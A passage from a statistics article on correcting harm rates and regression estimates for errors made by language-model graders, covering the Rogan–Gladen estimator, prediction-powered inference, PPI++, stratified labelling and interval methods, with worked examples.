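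That shortcut works because the original formula treats false positives and misses as about equally common. In the worked example, the grader makes 475 false positives and 50 misses, so an analyst would need the version from Christensen and colleagues, which has a separate rate for each.

Gao describes two ways to apply the correction. The additive version estimates the bias from the uncorrected coefficient and adds it back. In a regression with a single label, this multiplies the coefficient by 1 + a + b. The multiplicative version divides the coefficient by 1 − a − b. The two give nearly the same result when errors are rare. With the grader in the worked example, however, the uncorrected coefficient is 48% of the true one, and the additive correction raises it only to 73%. The multiplicative correction recovers the true coefficient if a and b are exact, but it becomes more sensitive to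 small errors in a and b as 1 − a − b approaches zero.

Other methods use the audited sample to predict the true label and then put the prediction into the main regression. Battaglia and colleagues found that when 1,000 of 25,000 observations were audited, intervals from these methods covered the true coefficient too rarely. The prediction is a generated regressor, and the intervals left out most of the uncertainty from estimating it on so few labels.

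The second remedy is to estimate the measurement model and the regression together, in one likelihood that averages over the possible true values. This works even when there is no formula for the bias, but it takes more computing and requires the analyst to assume a distribution for the regression errors. Battaglia and colleagues applied it to data on how 916 chief executives spent their time, where κ was only 0.44. Joint estimation and the ordinary method both gave a coefficient of 0.40 for the effect of a leadership index on log sales. When they discarded 90% of the recorded activities, κ rose to 4.26. The ordinary estimate fell to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant, while the joint estimate was 0.44.

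Christensen and Hansen (2026), in *Performing Valid Inference with AI/ML-Generated Covariates*, explain the bias corrections for practitioners and describe a Python package that implements them. Duan and Pelger (2026), in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, use a different estimator to combine model outputs with human labels. In their study of news sentiment and stock returns, uncorrected results varied substantially with the choice of model and prompt, while the corrected results were stable and had an interval about half as long as the one from human labels alone.

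### Pay and remote work

The main application of the bias correction is to wages in online job advertisements. A language model labels each advertisement by whether the job offers remote work, and a regression then relates the log of the posted wage to that label. The later version of the paper uses 16,315 advertisements for hotel and restaurant jobs in San Diego.

The classifier was about 98% accurate on a test set in which 28% of the texts offered remote work, and 97% of its positive labels were right. But remote work is rare in hotels and restaurants, and the classifier labelled only 2.4% of the San Diego advertisements as remote. In an audit of 1,000 advertisements, it labelled 26 as remote, and 9 of those labels were wrong. False positives made up about 1% of all observations in both the test set and the audit, but the share of positive labels that were wrong rose from 3% to 35%.

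| Method | Coefficient, no controls (95% interval) | Coefficient, with controls (95% interval) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.648 (0.600 to 0.697) | 0.364 (0.322 to 0.406) | Gao |
| Additive correction | 0.897 (0.668 to 1.126) | 0.521 (0.366 to 0.677) | Christensen and colleagues |
| Multiplicative correction | 1.052 (0.778 to 1.327) | 0.641 (0.446 to 0.836) | Gao |
| Joint estimation | 0.563 (0.532 to 0.595) | 0.448 (0.415 to 0.480) | Gao |

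Without controls, the uncorrected coefficient implies that remote jobs pay 91% more. The multiplicative correction raises this to 186%, while joint estimation lowers it to 76%. The joint estimate's interval overlaps neither of the corrected intervals, so at least one set of assumptions probably fails in these data. The corrections assume that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to wages among jobs with the same true remote status, which would be false if, for example, it tended to mislabel advertisements for managers. Joint estimation could go wrong if the assumed distribution of wages fits poorly. With controls for occupation and for full-time or part-time work, both remedies raise the estimate.

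The corrected intervals are also much wider than the uncorrected ones, by a factor of nearly six for the multiplicative version without controls. Most of the extra width comes from the audit, because nine false positives are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. This uncertainty is larger than the sampling error from all 16,315 advertisements, although in the theory it becomes negligible as the samples grow.

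## Correcting a harm rate with estimated sensitivity and specificity

A reported harm rate is a simple average of the grader's labels, so it is easier to correct than a regression that uses them. Epidemiologists face the same task when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Their formula removes the bias if they know the test's error rates. If they have to estimate those rates, a second formula gives the standard error of the corrected rate.

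### Inverting the flag rate

The flag rate is p = (1 − Sp) + Jθ. Subtracting the constant and dividing by the slope gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / J

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gave this adjustment for medical tests, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the worked example, the flag rate is 9.25%. The grader would flag 5% of the outputs even if none were harmful, and subtracting this leaves 4.25 percentage points. Each percentage point of harm adds 0.85 points to the flag rate, so dividing 4.25 by 0.85 gives the true harm rate of 5%.

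The formula fails when J is zero, because it divides by J. Rogan and Gladen argued that a procedure counts as a test only if it does better than chance, which makes J positive. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that the formula also works when J is negative, because a grader that flags harmless outputs more often than harmful ones still distinguishes between them.

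The correction assumes that both the probability of a flag given a harmful reference label and the probability given a harmless one are the same in the population being evaluated as in the population from which the validation sample was drawn. The standard errors below do not account for violations of this assumption.

The validation sample can have a different harm rate from the outputs under evaluation. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with fixed error rates, held the true harm rate among the outputs under evaluation at 50%, and varied the rate in the validation sample from 25% to 75%. The corrected estimate was unbiased at every rate they tested. An evaluator can therefore validate a grader on 200 harmful and 200 harmless outputs even if only 5% of the outputs under evaluation are harmful. But the harmful outputs in the validation sample must be as hard for the grader to recognize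 as those under evaluation, and so must the harmless ones. If the evaluator fills the harmful half with blatant examples, the estimated sensitivity will probably be too high.

### The standard error

The estimates of sensitivity and specificity are a genuine first step, so the logic of generated regressors applies to them. Rosin, Shook-Sa and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence*, write the whole calculation as stacked equations. Let f be 1 for a flagged output and 0 for a passed one:

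Σ(f − Se) = 0, over the m1 harmful validation outputs

Σ(1 − f − Sp) = 0, over the m0 harmless validation outputs

Σ(f − p) = 0, over the n graded outputs

(p + Sp − 1) − θ(Se + Sp − 1) = 0

The first three equations make the estimates of Se, Sp and p simple proportions, and the fourth is the Rogan–Gladen formula. Replacing the fourth with a straight-line approximation around the true values, and solving for the error in θ̂, gives

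θ̂ − θ ≈ [(p̂ − p) + (1 − θ)(Ŝp − Sp) − θ(Ŝe − Se)] / J

If no output belongs to more than one of the three groups, the three errors are independent and their variances add:

Var(θ̂) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + θ²Se(1 − Se)/m1] / J²

In practice, the evaluator substitutes estimates for the unknown true values. If the error rates were known exactly, only the first term would remain.

Suppose reviewers label another 400 outputs drawn at random from the same model. About 20 will be harmful and 380 harmless. If the estimated error rates equal the true ones, the corrected estimate is 5%, and its standard error is 1.35 points, compared with 0.29 points for the raw flag rate.

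| Estimate | Its standard error (points) | Change in θ̂ from a one-point error | Contribution to the standard error of θ̂ (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 85.2% |
| Sensitivity | 6.71 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 8.5% |
| Flag rate | 0.29 | 1.18 | 0.34 | 6.3% |

The specificity estimate contributes most of the variance, even though it is six times as precise as the sensitivity estimate. When harm is rare, the false alarm rate applies to nearly every output. If the true specificity is 0.94 instead of 0.95, the grader produces another 95 false alarms among the 9,500 harmless outputs. An error of 0.01 in sensitivity changes the number of flags by only 5, because there are 500 harmful outputs.

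Grading more outputs hardly helps. With a million graded outputs, the standard error would fall from 1.35 points to 1.31.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with the same imbalance. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The validation data came from another study, in which the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The 32 uninfected people account for about 80% of the variance, and the 221 infected people for almost none of it.

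### When the two samples overlap

An evaluator may prefer to label some of the 10,000 graded outputs instead of drawing new ones. If those outputs also stay in the flag rate, the errors are no longer independent. An unusually high number of false alarms among the labelled harmless outputs makes the estimated specificity too low and the flag rate too high. The two errors push θ̂ in opposite directions, so they partly cancel. This is the covariance between steps that the matrix R measures in the Murphy–Topel formula. If all the labelled outputs are among the n graded ones, it reduces the variance by

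2[(1 − θ)Sp(1 − Sp) + θSe(1 − Se)] / (nJ²)

When 400 of 10,000 graded outputs are labelled, accounting for the overlap lowers the standard error from 1.35 points to 1.30, so ignoring the overlap matters little. The resulting error grows with the share of outputs that are labelled. If every graded output is labelled, an identity in Fiedler shows that the estimator returns exactly the share that reviewers called harmful, regardless of the grader's classifications. With 400 such outputs, the true standard error is 1.09 points, but the formula for separate samples gives 2.15.

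Leaving the labelled outputs out of the flag rate removes this overlap and discards little data when they are few. But if both samples contain answers to the same prompts, they are still not independent, and the evaluator again needs to compute the variance at the prompt level.

### Which outputs to label

Since the three terms of the variance depend on m0 and m1 separately, the evaluator can try to choose the mix of labels that gives the smallest standard error. For a fixed total, the best ratio is

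m0/m1 = [(1 − θ)/θ] · √[Sp(1 − Sp) / (Se(1 − Se))]

Lee and colleagues propose a simpler rule:

m0/m1 = (1/p − 1) · √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

The allocation rule uses the flag rate in place of the unknown harm rate and assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1. The procedure first labels a pilot sample, for example ten outputs of each kind, to get rough error rates, and then uses the rule to allocate the remaining labels. In the paper's simulations, this gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

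In the worked example, 400 labels give the following standard errors.

| Allocation | Harmless labels | Harmful labels | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 200 | 200 | 1.76 |
| Lee and colleagues' rule | 350 | 50 | 1.37 |
| Best ratio | 373 | 27 | 1.35 |
| Random draw | 380 | 20 | 1.35 |

The equal split is the worst of the four because it uses half the labels to estimate sensitivity, which barely matters here. The rule from Lee and colleagues also assigns too many labels to harmful outputs, because the flag rate is nearly double the harm rate. Random sampling is almost as good as the best ratio.

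Random drawing also avoids the need to find a set number of harmful outputs. Reviewers can't tell which outputs are harmful until they read them, so finding 200 at a harm rate of 5% means reading about 4,000. Searching only flagged outputs would be quicker, but the estimated sensitivity would be 100% because the grader had already flagged every harmful output in the search.

### An interval for small validation samples

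The plain 95% interval around the corrected estimate runs from 2.3% to 7.7%. The interval is least reliable when one of the counts is small. With 20 harmful validation outputs and a sensitivity of 0.90, the grader has a 12% chance of flagging all 20. The estimated sensitivity is then 1, and the formula includes no uncertainty about it.

Lee and colleagues use an interval that Lang and Reiczigel developed in 2014 for disease prevalence. It adds one correct and one incorrect grade to each class of the validation sample, so that neither error rate can be exactly zero. It also adds about 1.92 flags and 1.92 passes to the graded outputs. The evaluator recalculates θ̂ and its standard error from the adjusted counts, and then moves the centre of the interval by

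2z²[θSe(1 − Se)/m1 − (1 − θ)Sp(1 − Sp)/m0]

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval and every quantity takes its adjusted value. Finally, the method cuts off any part of the interval below 0 or above 1. In the worked example, the adjustment lowers the estimated sensitivity from 0.900 to 0.864 and the estimated specificity from 0.950 to 0.948. The interval becomes 2.2% to 7.9%.

To test the interval, Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 graded outputs and 100 validation outputs of each kind. They repeated this 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates from 0 to 1. The adjusted interval had coverage close to 95% at every rate, while the interval around the raw flag rate had coverage close to zero at all but a few. The simulations used the same error rates to generate both samples, so the premise that these rates match was guaranteed to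 hold.

The researchers also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers, and the researchers estimated its error rates from a random 10% of the votes. The intervals for the six models' win rates had 95% to 99% coverage but were 18 to 27 points wide on average. Here too, the validation sample came from the same data as the test set.

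Researchers disagree about how much the adjustment matters. Rosin and colleagues simulated prevalence studies with 40 positive and 250 negative validation samples, and the plain interval had about the right coverage in almost every scenario. Its coverage fell to 90% or 91% when prevalence was 1% and specificity was 0.99. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of about a million data sets, in which the plain interval covered the true value far too rarely, while the Lang–Reiczigel interval had coverage close to 95%.

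Flor and colleagues also found the plain interval much shorter than the adjusted one. This is puzzling because the two differ little in the worked example. Leaving the validation terms out of the plain interval would produce such a gap, but Flor and colleagues describe Rogan and Gladen's method as allowing for uncertainty in the error rates. The adjusted interval is the safer choice because it did well in both sets of simulations that included it and is only slightly wider.

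### Weak graders

The variance is divided by J², so a weak grader makes the corrected rate very imprecise. If the sensitivity is 0.60 and the specificity is 0.70, J is 0.30. With the same 10,000 graded outputs and 400 random labels, the standard error is then 7.8 points, and the plain interval around 5% runs from about −10% to 20%. The variance is 33 times that in the worked example. The smaller J accounts for a factor of eight, and the rest comes from greater sampling variation in the flags and the error rates.

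Fiedler reports a case with an even lower J, in which Mistral Large judged whether the reasoning of another model, Gemma 3 12B, led to the right answers on biology questions. Mistral's J was about 0.09, with an interval that included zero. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%. Correcting with error rates measured on Gemma's own answers gave an estimate of 57.5%, with an interval from 0% to 100%. Fiedler recommends reporting J with a confidence interval next to any corrected rate.

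### Estimates below zero

The corrected rate is negative whenever the flag rate is lower than the estimated false alarm rate. This is common when harm is very rare. If the harm rate in the worked example were 1% instead of 5%, about 22% of validation samples with 400 random labels would produce a negative estimate.

When a corrected rate is negative, evaluators usually report zero. This truncation biases the estimator upward because it raises the negative estimates and leaves the others unchanged. Rosin and colleagues found that the truncated estimator overstated prevalence when prevalence was at most 5% and specificity at most 0.95. Without truncation, the bias was under 0.2 points in every scenario. An evaluator who averages corrected rates over several policy areas should therefore average before truncating. Flor and colleagues prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a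 prior distribution that gives no weight to values outside 0 to 1. Its errors stayed roughly centred on zero in the cases where the Rogan–Gladen estimate needed truncation.

A negative estimate can also be a sign that the error rates from the validation sample don't apply to the new outputs. Suppose a grader has an estimated specificity of 0.95 from 380 harmless outputs, but flags only 2% of 10,000 new ones. The corrected rate is −3.5%, which is more than two and a half standard errors below zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The grader probably has a lower false alarm rate on the new outputs than on the validation sample. Flor and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better not to correct until someone has checked the error rates. A positive estimate doesn't prove that the error rates apply, since the corrected rate of 8.4% in the earlier two-model example looked plausible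 but was wrong.

### When correction increases the error

Correction makes the estimate nearly unbiased but increases its variance. Mean squared error, the squared bias plus the variance, accounts for both. Greiner (2003), in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator*, showed that the corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the uncorrected one. According to Fiedler, Greiner derived this from a second-order approximation and confirmed it by simulation.

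In the worked example, correction is clearly worthwhile because it reduces the root mean squared error from 4.26 points to 1.35. But the first section also described a grader with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.99, whose misses and false alarms balance at a harm rate of about 2%. At that rate, the raw flag rate has almost no bias and a standard error of 0.14 points, and correcting it with 400 random labels raises the standard error to 1.27 points. However, the evaluator can't know that the errors balance without reference labels.

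Rankings show the same trade-off. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge six models on Chatbot Arena. When they used 10% of the votes for validation, raw scores recovered the exact order of the models in 86% of random splits, but corrected scores did so in only 46%. When they used 40%, corrected scores recovered the order in 75% of splits and raw scores in 61%. Gemini-3-Flash distorted the scores more as a judge. Its raw scores never gave the right order, while its corrected scores did in 37% of splits, even with the smaller validation sample.

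An evaluator can also estimate θ without the grader. If the 400 labelled outputs are a random sample of the population under evaluation, the share of them that is harmful is an unbiased estimate of θ. Its standard error is 1.09 points, compared with 1.35 for the corrected estimate. To reduce the standard error to half a point, an evaluator would need about 1,900 random labels without the grader, but about 5,100 with the Rogan–Gladen correction and 10,000 graded outputs.

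Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate has the smaller variance, assuming random labels and unlimited graded outputs. For a large validation sample the condition is

θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ)Sp(1 − Sp) + θSe(1 − Se)] / J²

For the grader in the worked example, this condition holds at harm rates between 7.6% and 86.5%. At a rate of 5%, its specificity would have to be above about 0.966. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition at any win rate, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

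The Rogan–Gladen estimator is more useful when the labelled outputs are not a random sample of the ones under evaluation. If they come from an earlier model, or if the evaluator deliberately included extra harmful ones, their harm rate is not an estimate of θ, but the grader's error rates on them may still apply.

With a random sample, the share of labels that are harmful (20 of 400) is itself an estimate of the harm rate, but the corrected estimator uses the labels only to measure how often the grader is wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a maximum-likelihood method that estimates θ, Se and Sp together from both samples. In the worked example, its variance formula gives a standard error of 0.85 points, smaller than that from either the corrected flag rate or the labels alone.

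## Correcting a harm rate from randomly labelled outputs

If reviewers label a random sample of the outputs under evaluation, the evaluator can measure directly how much the grader's mistakes change the flag rate, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The corrected harm rate is unbiased whatever causes the mistakes, and the best version of this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

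### The average grade minus the average error

Let f again be 1 for a flagged output and 0 for a passed one, and let y be 1 if the reference label is harmful and 0 if not. The grader's error on an output is f − y, or +1 for a false alarm and −1 for a miss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, subtract the average error in a small labelled sample from the average grade in a large unlabelled one:

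θ̂ = f̄n − (f̄m − ȳm)

Here f̄n is the flag rate among n graded outputs without labels, and f̄m and ȳm are the flag rate and the harm rate among m labelled ones. The method is usually abbreviated to PPI. For a simple average, it is the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used.

In the worked example, a typical random sample of 400 outputs contains 19 false alarms and 2 misses. The average error is (19 − 2)/400, or 4.25 percentage points. Subtracting it from the flag rate of 9.25% gives the true rate of 5%.

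PPI is unbiased. Over repeated samples, f̄n averages p. Each labelled output is a random draw from the same population, so f̄m − ȳm averages p − θ. The PPI estimate, f̄n − (f̄m − ȳm), therefore averages p − (p − θ) = θ. This proof doesn't assume that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are constant. Even if the grader made all its mistakes on medical questions, a random sample would include those mistakes about as often as they occur in the population.

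PPI therefore handles the earlier case, in which the grader raised more false alarms on a second model's outputs and correcting with its error rates from the first model gave 8.4%. In a random sample of the second model's own outputs, the grader's average error is 7.1 points. Subtracting this from the flag rate of 12.1% gives the true harm rate of 5%.

The labelled outputs have to be a random sample, and they aren't if reviewers skip the ones they find hard to judge. The grader also has to be finalized before anyone looks at the labels. If an evaluator rewrites the grader's prompt until it does well on the labelled outputs, the grader will make fewer mistakes on those outputs than on others, and the correction will be too small.

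### Why plain PPI can lose to the labels alone

Chen and colleagues give the variance of PPI for a yes/no grader:

Var(θ̂) = p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − θ)(1 − Sp) + θ(1 − Se) − (p − θ)²]/m

The first term is the sampling variance of the flag rate, and the second is the sampling variance of the average error. With 400 random labels and 10,000 other graded outputs, the standard error is 1.16 points. This is smaller than the 1.35 points from Rogan–Gladen but larger than the 1.09 points from the harmful share of the 400 labels alone, so an evaluator would get a more precise estimate by discarding the 10,000 grades than by using them this way. Even with unlimited grades, the standard error of PPI would be 1.13 points.

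The grader is wrong on 5.25% of outputs, and 5% of outputs are harmful, so the average error is about as hard to estimate as the harm rate. When harm is rare, plain PPI helps only if the grader's mistakes are rarer than harmful outputs.

Rearranging the formula shows what goes wrong:

θ̂ = ȳm + (f̄n − f̄m)

PPI starts from the human labels and adjusts for any difference in flag rates between the two samples. Suppose the labelled sample happens to contain 47 flagged outputs instead of the expected 37, which makes its flag rate 2.5 points too high. About half of flags are false, so the ten extra flagged outputs include only about five harmful ones. These raise the sample's harm rate by 1.2 points, but PPI subtracts the full 2.5 and estimates a harm rate of 3.7%.

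Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the adjustment a weight λ (lambda):

θ̂ = ȳm + λ(f̄n − f̄m)

Any λ chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because f̄n − f̄m averages zero. The variance is smallest at

λ* = Cov(y, f) / [(1 + m/n)·Var(f)]

For a yes/no grader, Cov(y, f)/Var(f) equals the harmful share among flagged outputs minus the harmful share among passed ones. In the worked example, that is 48.6% − 0.55%, or 0.48, and dividing by 1.04 gives a λ* of 0.46. The standard error falls to 0.85 points.

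The Rogan–Gladen estimator belongs to the same family. If the labels are a random sample, the linear approximation used for its standard error reduces to ȳm + (f̄n − f̄m)/J, so its λ is 1/J.

| Estimate | λ | Standard error (points) | Random labels needed for the same precision without a grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 1.09 | 400 |
| PPI++ | 0.46 | 0.85 | 659 |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 1.16 | 352 |
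| Rogan–Gladen | 1.18 | 1.35 | 259 |

The variance is a parabola in λ with its minimum at λ* = 0.46, so it rises as λ moves away from that value in either direction. Since λ* is at most 1, and 1/J is at least 1 for a grader that beats chance, Rogan–Gladen is further from λ* than plain PPI. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' algebraic proof that, in large samples, plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect. Human labels alone have a smaller variance than plain PPI whenever λ* is below one half.

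In practice, evaluators have to estimate λ from the same labels. In large samples this doesn't reduce precision, and PPI++ is at least as precise as the labels alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated predictions with low, medium and high noise. PPI++ performed like plain PPI when noise was low, like the labels alone when it was high, and better than both when it was medium. With few labels, the estimate of λ is noisy, which can add variance and a little bias to the estimated harm rate.

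### The efficient estimator

Chen and colleagues also ask how small the variance can get. An influence function describes how much each observation moves an estimate, and the efficient influence function is the one with the smallest variance in large samples. It leads to the estimator

θ̂ = average of μ̂(f) over all outputs + average of y − μ̂(f) over labelled outputs

where μ̂(f) is the estimated probability of harm given the grade. With a yes/no grader, μ̂ has two values, which are the harmful shares among the flagged and the passed outputs in the labelled sample. The second average is then exactly zero, and what remains is the two-point calibration curve described earlier under generated regressors. Its large-sample variance equals that of PPI++ with the best λ and that of the maximum-likelihood method.

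The three methods differ when the grader gives a score. PPI++ can only use a straight line to relate scores to harm, while μ̂ can be any curve. Chen and colleagues simulated a three-level score with an increasingly curved relation to the outcome. Every corrected method kept roughly its nominal coverage, and the estimators with a flexible μ̂ had the shortest intervals. If μ̂ has the wrong shape, the second average removes the resulting bias, whereas averaging the calibrated scores alone would not.

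The researchers then compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using about 40 to 50 human labels per pair and two language models as judges. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and the efficient estimator, 35 to 44 for plain PPI, and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. The comparison did not include an estimate from the human labels alone, for which the ordinary formula gives intervals about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges therefore seem to have added little or no precision. They were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

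### How many labels a grader can save

With unlimited grades, the variance of PPI++ is the variance from labels alone multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ (rho) is the correlation between grades and reference labels. Matching that variance without a grader would take 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that no unbiased estimator based on random labels and yes/no grades can do better, unless it uses information about the outputs beyond the grades.

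In the worked example, ρ² is 0.41 and the limit is 1.69. An estimate from 400 labels and the grader can't be more precise than one from 677 labels alone, no matter how many outputs the grader grades. If the harm rate were 1% and the grader's error rates stayed the same, the limit would be only 1.15.

Dorner and colleagues also found that the limit is at most 2 whenever the grader's rate of agreement with the reference labels is no higher than the evaluated model's score, which for a harm rate is its share of harmless outputs. The condition holds in the worked example, where the grader agrees with 94.75% of labels and 95% of outputs are harmless. A grader can therefore more than double the value of random labels only if it makes mistakes less often than the model produces harmful outputs.

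A more general version of the theorem covers better graders. If the grader makes ε times as many mistakes as there are harmful outputs, with ε at most 1, the limit is 2/ε. For each label to be worth ten labels without a grader, the grader would have to be wrong on at most 1% of outputs when 5% are harmful, or at most 0.02% when 0.1% are harmful.

In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, a comparison of chatbot answers, the gain from yes/no judgments stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, and current graders may well have higher correlations. But the theorem depends only on how often the grader is wrong compared with how often the model is, so a better grader helps little if the models it grades also become safer.

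### Labelling some outputs more often than others

The limit applies when the outputs to be labelled are drawn uniformly at random. An evaluator can avoid it by using the grades to choose which outputs reviewers read. The choice must still be random, and every output must have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

If π is the probability that reviewers label a given output, the evaluator counts its label y as y/π. The output contributes y/π with probability π and 0 otherwise, so its expected contribution is y. Dividing the sum of these contributions by the total number of outputs, labelled or not, gives an unbiased estimate of the harm rate, again without any assumption about the grader's errors.

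Suppose reviewers label 200 of the 925 flagged outputs and 200 of the 9,075 passed ones. Each labelled flagged output stands for about 4.6 outputs, and each labelled passed output for about 45. The calculation is the same as weighting the harmful share in each group by the group's size:

θ̂ = 0.0925 × (harmful share among flagged) + 0.9075 × (harmful share among passed)

The standard error is about 0.59 percentage points, including the uncertainty in the flag rate. Without a grader, it would take about 1,350 randomly labelled outputs to match it. The weights are essential because the estimate without them would be 24.6%, the expected share of harmful outputs among the 400 labelled.

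The gain comes from labelling more of the flagged outputs, where reviewers' answers are hard to predict because about half the outputs are harmful. But labelling too few passed outputs removes the gain. With 360 flagged and 40 passed outputs, the standard error is 1.10 points, no better than with 400 random labels and no grader. The best split is about 163 flagged and 237 passed, but its standard error of 0.58 points is hardly lower than the equal split's.

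Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, separated the gain from choosing which outputs to label from the gain from correcting the estimate. They replayed evaluations on four datasets fully labelled by people, so they could compare each estimate with the full result. Their reference method divides outputs into groups with similar scores, labels the same fraction of each group, and weights the human averages by group size. With ten groups, the best fixed linear correction reduced mean squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27% in their main tests.

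With a yes/no grader, all outputs within the flagged or passed group have the same grade, so once the two groups are sampled separately, the grades add no further information. Labelling 37 flagged and 363 passed outputs, in proportion to the groups' sizes, gives a standard error of 0.85 percentage points, the same as using PPI++ after labelling 400 outputs at random.

Groups can also follow topic or language. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply PPI++ separately within each group, with its own λ, and then weight the results. If w is a group's share of the population, the variance for an average is

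Σ w²[λ²·Var(f)/n + Var(y − λf)/m]

where the sum runs over groups and every quantity inside it belongs to that group. This helps most when the grader's accuracy varies between groups. A grader might deserve a high λ on English answers and a λ near zero in a language it reads badly.

The best allocation depends on how labels vary within each group, which is unknown before they are collected. One option is to estimate this variation from a first batch of labels, but Liu and colleagues found mixed results. On a dataset with 19 question-answering systems, a cautious version of this method reduced the error for 17 systems compared with an allocation based on scores alone. On the three preference datasets, it improved only one of eight configurations. For the 19 systems, ordinary 95% intervals that pooled the first batch with the later labels covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.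 Those intervals assumed a fixed sampling design, but the first batch had influenced which labels came next. An even split chosen in advance avoids this problem because the design doesn't depend on any of the labels.

### Intervals when few misses turn up

The standard error of 0.59 points is correct, but the usual interval is still unreliable. On average, only about one of the 200 labelled passed outputs is harmful. Each one that reviewers find raises the estimate by 0.45 points, and there is a 33% chance that they find none. When they find none, the estimate is about 4.5%, and the formula treats the harmful share among passed outputs as exactly zero. The nominal 95% interval covers the true rate only about 70% of the time in those samples, and about 90% of the time over all samples.

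The Clopper–Pearson interval for a proportion is exact, so it avoids the normal approximation and has at least its nominal coverage at any sample size. The evaluator calculates a 97.5% interval for the harmful share in each group, multiplies its ends by the group's weight, and adds the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together. Each group's interval excludes the true share with a probability of at most 2.5%, so the combined interval excludes the true harm rate with a probability of at most 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same approach in the original PPI paper to combine a confidence set for the average grade with one for the average error.

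The table shows the results if reviewers find 97 harmful outputs among the 200 flagged ones. It treats the flag rate as known, so the intervals are for the harm rate among the 10,000 graded outputs.

| Harmful outputs found among 200 passed | Estimate | Normal 95% interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 3.8% to 5.1% | 3.7% to 7.2% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 3.8% to 6.0% | 3.7% to 8.1% |

The exact interval is cautious because it allows for both groups being at their extremes at once. Most of its extra width is on the upper side, where undetected harm would put the true rate.

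A bootstrap is less suitable here. It redraws labelled outputs with replacement, separately within each group, and recalculates the estimate many times. This works well when reviewers have found a reasonable number of harmful and harmless outputs in both groups. But if they have found no harmful outputs among the passed ones, every redrawn sample will also have none, and the bootstrap interval will be too short for the same reason as the normal interval.

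With 400 labels drawn uniformly, the PPI++ interval also depends on a few misses, about two on average. Chen and colleagues calculate their intervals on the log-odds scale and convert the ends back, which keeps them between 0 and 1. For an estimate of 5% with a standard error of 0.85 points, this moves the 95% interval from 3.3%–6.7% to 3.6%–7.0%. Using the log-odds scale gives the interval a more sensible shape but adds no information about misses.

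For small samples, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, instead estimate the harm rate and the grader's error rates together by maximum likelihood, restricting the error rates to 75% credible intervals calculated from the labelled outputs. This adds some bias but lowers the variance. Mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods that did not divide outputs into groups, and a version with groups did up to about 30% better than the strongest competitor. The gains were largest with few labels. The method can't reveal a kind of miss that is absent from the labelled sample.

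### Labelling only the flagged outputs

If reviewers see only the flagged outputs, every passed output has a selection probability of zero, and no weight can make up for its absence. This is true even though nearly all the harm reviewers find will be in the flagged outputs.

Suppose reviewers read all 925 flagged outputs and find that 450 are harmful. They know that the harm rate among the 10,000 graded outputs is at least 4.5%, but not how many harmful outputs the grader passed. A sensitivity of 0.90 and a harm rate of 5% would produce these counts, but so would a sensitivity of 0.45, a specificity of about 0.947 and a harm rate of 10%. The flagged counts are the same in both cases, but the passed outputs include 50 harmful ones in the first case and 550 in the second.

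Outputs that the grader passes with high confidence need checking too. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of safety judges, human reviewers found ten harmful responses among those that the judge under test had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the ten, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the rest. Weights also matter within the passed group. Refusals made up 94.5% of the study's relevant pool and substantive answers 5.5%, and the researchers used these shares to reweight the harmful rates that reviewers found.

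Ten cases are enough to show that several graders can all return zero where people recognize harm, but too few to estimate how often strong graders miss the same harms. An evaluator who wants to label few of the outputs that graders confidently pass can give those outputs a low selection probability, but it has to be above zero.

### When the labels come from another model

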